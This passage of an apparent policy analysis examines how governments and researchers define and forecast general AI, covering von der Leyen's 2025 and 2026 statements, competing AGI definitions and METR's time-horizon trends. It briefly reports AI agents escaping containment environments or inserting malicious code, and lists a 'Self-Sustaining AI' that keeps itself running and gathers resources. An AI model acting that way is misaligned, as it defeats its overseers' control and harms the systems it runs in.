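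The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask what the statement was based on. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations, which were remarks by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

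On 10 November the Council published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later Shrishak and Birhane, who had helped to write it, counted more than 200 signatories. The scientists called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' remarks marketing, in passages reproduced on a Czech blog, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They also argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They asked her to retract the statement, check such claims carefully in future and seek impartial scientific advice.

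Press reports made her claim sound stronger than it was. Combs described it as a statement about superintelligence, a word she had not used in the speech. MLex wrote in its summary that she claimed AI would *reach* human-level reasoning, when she had said "approach".

The scientists were right about the sources. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI developers train their models, so all three executives gain when investors expect rapid progress, and their agreement shouldn't be counted as three independent findings. The Commission could have looked for surveys, test results or the views of researchers with no stake in these companies. Some of the scientists' other arguments were weaker. A financial motive is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it doesn't make the claim false, and heads of AI companies see models that outsiders have not yet tested. The scientists also complained that the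 remarks lacked "formal proof", which no forecast of a technology can have, and they called the statement inaccurate in November 2025, before the year it referred to had begun.

The Commission's spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. The spokesperson said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This answer returned to the sound part of von der Leyen's argument, but it denied a stronger claim than she had made and did not explain what approaching human reasoning would involve.

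With 2026 almost over, nobody can say for certain whether she was right, because she gave no test or threshold. If matching specialists on doctoral-level science questions is enough, AI had already met the standard by late 2025. If AI must come close to people across most mental work, the claim looks wrong, or at least premature, because the leading models are still uneven. "Approach" is also vague, since a system can approach human ability for decades without reaching it.

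The spokesperson's weaker claim has held up better, and the AI100 committee's conclusion supports it. The scientists' complaint about the Commission's methods also remains valid, however capable AI has since become, because even if the executives were right, the Commission had no way of knowing it in May 2025.

### The Commission in September 2026

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on chief executives, who this time wanted restraint. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she said the heads of the most advanced AI companies had told the EU that it was time to slow down on models that help to build better versions of themselves. She did not name them. Their interest is less obvious here, since a slower pace could cost them sales but also protect companies that are already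 ahead.

She also cited AI agents that had escaped the environments built to contain them or had inserted malicious code. Investigators can check such incidents in a way they cannot check an executive's expectation. Her own predictions were vague. She warned that coming models would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale and that adversaries would have them "soon".

The measures she announced do not depend on a date for AGI. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main frontier laboratories and work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Help Net Security names Canada and Britain among the partners. If that work succeeds, the EU will rely less on what the laboratories' executives choose to tell it.

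The case for von der Leyen's industrial strategy depends more on how capable AI becomes. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*, noted that in 2025 the Commission had treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Von der Leyen was now saying that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. That is sensible if AI remains a tool sold by many competing firms, but relying on foreign companies is much riskier if a few of them are about to own systems that can do most mental work. She did say that Europe still needed some AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security, but not how likely she thought either future was.

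### Washington, Beijing and the word "general"

Soares and Jahangir report that some US officials and technology executives oppose slowing down because they fear handing China an advantage. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, acted on that fear in November 2024, when its first recommendation of the year was for Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission set a demanding standard for AGI, which would have to be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

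The recommendation included neither a date nor a probability, though the case for a crash programme depends heavily on both. A government that thought AGI unlikely within ten years would probably rather spend the money on chips, electricity and research that are useful anyway. In a race, each side may also cut back on safety testing when it believes the other is close to AGI.

Translation makes it harder to judge whether China is in such a race. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and Chinese officials have used it in programmes that largely concern large language models. Depending on the translation, an American reader might see a national race to match the human mind or support for better chatbots. Some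 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly pursue AGI, but a company's ambition is poor evidence of a state programme.

Congress later took a more careful approach, asking for an assessment before committing itself to a race. In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, it ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include analysing where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, and preparing a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. To be of much use for planning, its assessment will have to define AGI and give probabilities, which none of the bodies in the table below has done.

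| Body or speaker | Term used | Date or probability | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts for the UN Council of Presidents, 2025 | AGI | May well arrive within the decade | Members' own views, measured trends, other research |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Self-improving agents | "Long-term" | No dated forecast of AGI |
| OECD expert group, 2024 | AGI | "By 2027 or sooner", as a question | Predictions by some experts and industry leaders |
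| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Frontier AI | None | None on timing |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | General-purpose AI; AGI in the glossary | No date for AGI; plateau to sharp acceleration by 2030 | Measured trends and scenarios |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | None | Capabilities and training computation |
| European Commission, April 2025 | AGI | Next generation to move "towards" it | None for that sentence |
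| von der Leyen, May 2025 | "Human reasoning" | AI to approach it in 2026 | Remarks by three chief executives |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | AGI | None | None on timing in the recommendation |
| US defence act for 2026 | AGI | None; analysis due January 2027 | For the new committee to assess |

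## Defining general AI so that a forecast can be checked

Before the Pentagon's new committee can tell Congress how likely AGI is, it will have to decide what would count as AGI. The definition should allow people who disagree about a forecast today to agree later on whether the event happened. A forecast of "at least one millimetre of rain in the airport's gauge tomorrow" meets this standard. A comparable forecast of AGI would need a list of tasks, a group of people whom the system has to match, and someone with the authority to decide whether it has matched them. Most definitions leave out at least one of these.

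### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) restates this with "match or exceed" in place of "outperform". That standard is easier to meet, because a system that only matches people would satisfy it but not OpenAI's.

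The word "most" also needs a unit. Suppose desk work makes up 40% of a country's jobs but 60% of its wages (both figures are invented). A system that outperformed people at all desk work and nothing else would be AGI if measured by wages, but not by jobs. AI can also change the wages themselves. If it made legal advice almost free, legal work would shrink as a share of what the economy pays for, and a system that did legal work would cover less "economically valuable" work than before. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the weights in advance, for example at 2025 wages.

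The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which the system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This specifies whom the system is compared with and removes the argument over "most", but falling short in one occupation is enough to delay AGI. A system that beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and engineers would still fail if it were only an average psychotherapist.

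In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed defining AGI by levels of performance. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso AGI" the 99th. They placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", so a forecast that uses this scale has to specify a level. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD objects that the top level, at which a system outperforms everyone at everything, is too abstract to measure in practice. The lower levels are easier to measure, given a sample of skilled people and an agreed list of tasks, but Morris and colleagues left that list for later work.

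### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability rather than economic value, as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can evidently agree on a definition, since the group includes Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn, who had both served among the nine experts for the UN Council of Presidents, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods.

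Hendrycks and colleagues started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, of which they dropped six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They ended up with ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

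GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. The weights don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, since that requires full marks on every ability, but they do affect how close AGI appears. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 51%. A single total can also hide a crippling weakness. A system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

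A full score is harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastering every area tested, from calculus to keeping a musical beat. Many graduates would fall short. The sample questions are also in English and reflect particular cultures, so a government elsewhere would have to adapt the test before using it.

### The OECD's nine scales

In 2025, the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. Each of the nine indicators is a five-level scale for one area of ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything that people can do in that area. The OECD calls level 5 on all nine scales "a possible benchmark" for human-level general intelligence. Hobbs and colleagues used this benchmark as one definition of AGI, while noting that definitions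 vary.

The ratings below, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, are for the best AI of November 2024 and are now two years old. The examples of level 5 come from the OECD's full descriptions of the scales.

| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Example of what level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Learning any language on the fly from small datasets |
| Social interaction | 2 | Fitting into any social setting and learning its norms |
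| Problem solving | 2 | Solving messy real-world problems that cut across several fields |
| Creativity | 3 | Writing an international bestseller that critics praise |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Finding a file with a name like "eclipse" and emailing it to a colleague |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Doing scientific research or arguing a legal case |
| Vision | 3 | Understanding changing scenes in real time as well as people do |
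| Manipulation | 2 | Helping a person to get dressed |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Assisting people with disabilities at home |

The top levels of the OECD's scales are not equally hard to reach. Any competent office assistant can find a file and send it, but almost nobody can write an international bestseller, and no human can learn any language on the fly from a small dataset. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A system could therefore match an ordinary adult in every respect and still not be AGI by this standard.

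The rule for awarding a level also needs tightening. The OECD says in one chapter that a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, and in another that a rating means AI can reproduce "all aspects" of it. In 2024, the experts put language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language because the models reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as they went along. The models received a 3 because they met most of the other requirements. Under the "all aspects" rule, they would presumably have received a 2.

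Tests do not yet exist for much of the upper range. The OECD identified 11 benchmark tasks for robotic manipulation, but none covers levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications and found three at level 4 and none at level 5. Where tests are missing, the experts rely on judgement, and the OECD expects many researchers to disagree with the results. It planned regular updates from early 2026, monthly surveys of experts and, from 2027, work on new tests to fill the gaps. Until those tests exist, a forecast that AI will reach level 5 is partly a prediction of how experts will rate it.

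The ratings also describe the best performance in each field, which may come from different machines. The example of level 3 creativity was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models were typically at level 2. If nine machines each reached level 5 on a different scale, the published table would show level 5 on all nine scales even though no single machine was general.

Because the OECD's version of AGI requires all nine scales, AGI arrives only when the slowest of them reaches level 5. If *F*₁(*t*) to *F*₉(*t*) are the chances that each scale gets there by year *t*, then

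*F*(*t*) ≤ the smallest of *F*₁(*t*), …, *F*₉(*t*).

If AGI means reaching level 5 on all nine scales, a forecaster who gives robots a 5% chance of reaching level 5 in manipulation by 2030 cannot give AGI more than a 5% chance by then, even if AI is certain to reach level 5 on the other eight. The scales are still useful for tracking which abilities lag behind. The OECD (2026) also mapped them to occupations to estimate which jobs are most exposed to which kinds of AI.

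### Metaculus's checklists

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, replaces general descriptions with lists of tests. For its question on "weakly general" AI, a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
- do better than three-quarters of candidates on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
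- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The criteria in the question on the first "general" AI are harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

The requirements of these tests are clearer than those of the other definitions. But the people who wrote them had to guess years ahead which tasks only a general system could do, and developers have since built models that do very well on exam questions without matching people across most mental work. A far more capable system could also leave the question unresolved for years because nobody had tried it on a required task, such as playing an old video game.

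### How the definitions would rule on one system

In their fastest scenario, Hobbs and colleagues put AI at level 5 on the seven OECD scales from language to vision, and at level 4 on manipulation and robotic intelligence. A single system with this profile could conduct research and argue in court. Its robots could unload a dishwasher and cook with whatever is in the kitchen, but they would be less efficient than people, might need someone to confirm what they do, and could not yet help a person dress.

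| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | The unit for "most", and whether the system beats people or only equals them |
| OECD, level 5 on all scales | No | Two scales are at level 4 |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, probably "Competent" or higher | Physical tasks don't count; someone must measure the percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably | Physical skills don't count; hearing and speed need their own tests |
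| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Almost certainly, once tested | Four tests, none of them physical |
| Metaculus, "general" | Probably | Whether a level 4 robot can build the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not shown | Level 5 doesn't establish that the system beats 90% of professionals in every desk job |

So a forecaster who said "AGI by 2035" could be right under one definition and wrong under another, even if everyone agreed on what the machine can do. The two definitions that include physical skill also require different levels of it. The OECD lists object assembly as a typical level 4 task, so this system's robot might pass Metaculus's physical test even though it keeps the system from being AGI by the OECD's standard.

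Mental skills are also harder to separate from physical ones than they seem. The OECD describes full human social interaction as embodied, meaning it takes place between beings with bodies over a long period. A chatbot with no body therefore could not reach level 5 in social interaction. A system could fit the profile in the example only if it had a body good enough for social life but not for dressing someone, or if the OECD dropped the requirement for a body.

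A government should choose a definition that fits its question. A ministry that plans care for the elderly needs the physical scales, because a system that cannot help people dress leaves much of the work to human carers. A ministry worried about machines that speed up weapons research can leave those scales out, and it would be a mistake for it to wait for robots to catch up.

### One model, two scores

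ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

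The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each situation, manages its record of what has happened, and carries out its moves. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every developer's models. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works with. If a forecaster had asked in the spring whether any model would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, without specifying a harness, the answer would now be yes with one and no with the other.

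Both scores are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing models because it does not reward a company for building better software (a harness) around its own model. The higher one may be closer to what customers get, since they use the model with such software. A forecast of what AI will be able to do should probably allow any harness, with limits on cost and human help. If the forecast is about the model itself, it should specify the harness in advance.

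Even a score of 99.9% would not establish that Astra was AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that. ARC tests measure abstract reasoning, which falls under just one of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. A perfect score is little evidence of whether a system can remember last week's work or follow a conversation in a noisy room. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area masks a weakness in another. For instance, a system that cannot form lasting memories may instead keep a huge record of recent text in view. This can work for a puzzle that takes an hour but fail in a job that takes months.

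François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has instead suggested that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. This criterion avoids relying on any one test, but it makes AGI's arrival hard to date, because even if nobody can devise such a test this year, someone might next year.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check much of that, but profit is a poor measure of generality. As Hendrycks and colleagues observe, a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally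 intelligent.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. An outside panel was a sensible way to handle that conflict, but the companies' announcement did not say who would sit on it or what test they would apply. Anyone outside the companies trying to forecast the verdict would have been guessing at the views of unknown people. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress.

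Other definitions differ in how they decide whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus accepts a direct demonstration or a credible statement by the developer, and leaves disputes to the question's author and two AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists, which guarantees an answer but makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinions. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade a system and leave readers to judge whether the grading is reasonable. That suits a research tool, but two honest graders could announce AGI in different years.

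Governments could combine the best parts of these arrangements in a rule like this one (the details are invented): "AGI has arrived if, by 31 December 2035, at least eight of twelve named assessors, none with a financial interest in the developer, find that a single system has all aspects of level 5 on all nine OECD scales, as worded in 2025. The assessors must have direct access to the system. If they are refused access, the answer is no." Fixing the wording prevents later revisions of the scales from changing what is being forecast.

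The last sentence of the rule is the most debatable. It gives a definite answer when a company or an army keeps its best system secret, but that answer may be wrong in the case that worries a defence ministry most. The ministry could let the assessors rely on leaked or classified evidence, but then the public could not check the verdict. Either way, the rule should specify whether it counts the day the system first met the standard or the day the assessors said so, since these could be a year or more apart.

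### Whether AGI is the right target

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is the wrong goal for AI research, so better definitions would not be enough. They say that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, and that its vagueness encourages claims nobody can refute. Definitions that look purely technical hide choices about which abilities are worth having, and companies may adopt a goal because it is profitable rather than because it has merit. The promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. The people affected by the results and experts from other disciplines have little say. They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them.

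They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt and concede that such efforts might succeed. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal largely because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix. If the field needs a common aim, they would choose benefiting people.

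This is a strong argument about what researchers should try to build, but a weaker one against forecasting. A government can forecast floods without making floods a goal. If several rich companies are trying to build AGI, officials have reason to ask whether they will succeed, even if the companies ought to be doing something else. The objection to vagueness does apply to forecasts, but forecasters can address it by following the recommendation to be specific and forecasting several narrower thresholds.

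Hendrycks and colleagues list some kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. "Self-Sustaining AI" could keep itself running indefinitely and acquire resources. "Recursive AI" could develop much better AI without any human input. "Replacement AI" could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

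Different parts of a government need to know about different items on this list. A health ministry should prepare for the first item regardless of the system's other abilities. The last item matters most to a finance ministry, because income tax depends on people having paid work. The system in the worked example would not qualify as Replacement AI, since its robots are still less efficient than people, but it might well be Recursive AI.

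These thresholds still need resolution criteria. "Markedly more advanced" is no clearer than "most economically valuable work" until someone names a test and a margin. But such criteria are easier to write for one ability than for the whole human mind. For Recursive AI, assessors could check whether a developer has produced a model that beats its predecessor by a stated margin on a named set of tests, and confirm from the developer's records that no person wrote code or chose experiments.

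Narrow forecasts cannot entirely replace the broad one, because the effects of AI also depend on how many kinds of work it takes over at once. If AI takes over translation, translators can look for other work, but they have far fewer jobs to move to if it takes over most desk jobs at about the same time. The chance of that combination can't be calculated from the separate forecasts alone. Suppose each of five abilities has a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2035. The chance that all five do is about 3% if they advance independently, but 50% if a single breakthrough would deliver them all together. A government that needs the combined probability has to ask for it directly.

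## Extrapolating measured trends

A government that has chosen a definition of AGI still has to estimate how quickly AI is approaching it. A common method is to measure how fast AI systems are improving and extend the trend. The OECD built its scenarios for 2030 partly in this way, using measurements by METR, and the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report projected trends of the same kind. To get a date for AGI from such a trend, forecasters must also assume how the trend will change and what length of task a system must complete to count as general, and these assumptions affect the date more than the measurements do.

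### How METR measures a time horizon

The January 2026 version of METR's task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

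An AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here P(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. METR chooses *h* and β separately for each system so that the curve matches that system's results as closely as possible. The larger β is, the more steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

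When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*h*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.86, it is about a fifth. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about one or two hours.

A "time horizon" measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI system keeps working. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another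 third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the project would be faster.

### The series and its doubling time

METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models when it released the new tasks in January. The table shows five of those models and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February. The figure for Opus 4.6 dates from March.

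| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
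| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | Not given here |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are probably somewhat too high.

The measured speed of the trend depends on the start date and the tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the change of tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

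If the doubling time stays the same, the horizon after a time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. Going from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which would end in January 2027 at the fastest of the three rates, in June 2027 at the middle one and in February 2028 at the slowest. At 80% success the starting point is much lower, at about 70 minutes (by arithmetic from METR's March analysis, which gives an adjusted figure of 1 hour 16 minutes and puts it 9% above the ordinary one). The month-long task then arrives between November 2027 and December 2029.

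METR's January tasks cannot confirm such a projection, because none takes people more than 30 hours. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated", meaning the best models already succeed at most of its tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

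METR has since begun to measure longer work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evidence, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes far longer tasks than before, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The horizons and doubling times above come from the earlier set of tasks, so they can't simply be joined to results from the new one.

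### How the OECD got from 2027 to 2037

In an annex to their scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues estimated when AI would reach the capabilities of the fastest scenario, in which it matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They started from GPT-5 and a doubling time of seven months. If the doubling time never changes, AI reaches those capabilities by 2037. If each doubling comes 3% faster than the one before, it reaches them in 2034. At 10% it does so in 2030, the year the scenario describes, and at 30% in 2027.

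A short formula shows where this ten-year spread comes from. Let *q* be the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, so that *q* is 0.9 if each doubling takes 10% less time. The doublings then take *d*, *dq*, *dq*² and so on, and the time needed for *n* of them is

*T*(*n*) = *d*(1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is exactly 1, the time is *nd*. Hobbs and colleagues do not give the number of doublings in the annex or the endnotes, but about 20 doublings, counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025, roughly reproduce all four of their dates. Everything in this table except the OECD's dates is calculated on that basis.

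| Each doubling takes | *q* | Time for 20 doublings | Date reached | OECD's date | Date of infinite task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 1 | 140 months | April 2037 | 2037 | Never |
| 3% less time | 0.97 | 106 months | June 2034 | 2034 | January 2045 |
| 10% less time | 0.9 | 61 months | September 2030 | 2030 | June 2031 |
| 30% less time | 0.7 | 23 months | July 2027 | 2027 | July 2027 |

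The last column follows from the formula. When *q* is below 1, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doublings accumulate, so the total time cannot exceed *d*/(1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.9, that limit is 70 months, so by June 2031 the horizon would have doubled infinitely many times and a system could complete tasks of any length.

Under that assumption, the forecast date depends almost entirely on the choice of 10% and very little on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs 20 doublings gets September 2030, and raising the requirement to 1,000 doublings only moves the date to June 2031. At 30%, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, far less time than any developer needs to train and test a new model.

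Steady doubling avoids the infinity, but its later values are still hard to interpret. Twenty doublings turn GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes into about 27 million minutes, which is 52 years of work without a break, or some 227 years at 2,000 hours a year. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the measure breaks down as an indicator for tasks longer than about one month, which they count as 43,830 minutes, or every minute of a calendar month. The horizon would pass that limit after about 11 doublings, which at a steady seven months each means late 2031. About nine of the twenty doublings on the way to 2037 therefore fall in a range where, by the paper's own reasoning, task length is a poor guide to ability.

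Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the exact projections illustrative and the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They relied mainly on research literature and interviews to build the scenarios. Their four dates are most useful as a sensitivity test, showing how much the answer changes when one input changes. The annex's date of 2030 depends on the 10% assumption, so it would be misleading for a minister to quote it as an OECD finding.

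### Whether the data favour acceleration

METR's results so far are compatible with several values of *q*. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the January data: steady doubling, two kinds of accelerating growth, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. With steady doubling, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month around September 2028, and with the faster of the accelerating curves around November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the corresponding dates are July 2032 and December 2029, which widens the gap to about two and a half years. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon.

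A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that steady doubling or slightly faster growth would fit the whole period best. After the older models were added to the reanalysis, the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer record also has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well.

There is a theoretical case for some acceleration. In a January 2026 note for METR on the measure's limitations, one of its main creators thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon. If so, and if AGI ever arrives, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling, though the argument does not indicate when. The same note warns that in one well-known model of AI timelines, changing the assumed rate of acceleration can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028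 and 2050.

There is also recent evidence of acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, largely because it uses AI in its own research. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A single speedup does not establish that every future doubling will take less time than the last.

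Other pressures could slow the trend. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon grew along with the computing power that developers used for training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a relationship in which slower growth in computing power brings proportionally slower growth in the horizon. Hobbs and colleagues expect limits on electricity to make the current pace harder to sustain from about 2030. In their "progress slows" scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. With *q* at 1.3, the same formula gives an 80% horizon of about 12 hours in mid-2030, compared with about 135 hours if doubling stays steady.

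### Checking the stalled scenario against 2026

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, so their analysis can be checked against later measurements. In their "progress stalls" scenario, the horizon levels off at twice its October 2025 level. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes, which puts the scenario's limit at 52 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, above that limit.

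This appears to exceed the cap, but METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and GPT-5's 26 minutes come from the older set. On the newer set, METR's estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. (Hobbs and colleagues give the older estimate as 137 minutes in a table and 217 in the text, apparently a mistake for 2 hours 17 minutes.) If GPT-5's 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the cap on the new tasks would be about 80 minutes, and Opus 4.6 would be below it.

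The 50% horizons allow a fairer comparison because both models were measured on the new tasks. Twice GPT-5's 214 minutes is a little over seven hours, and Opus 4.6 reached twelve. But when METR left out the tasks it has made public, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly twice GPT-5's, because the model had done unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

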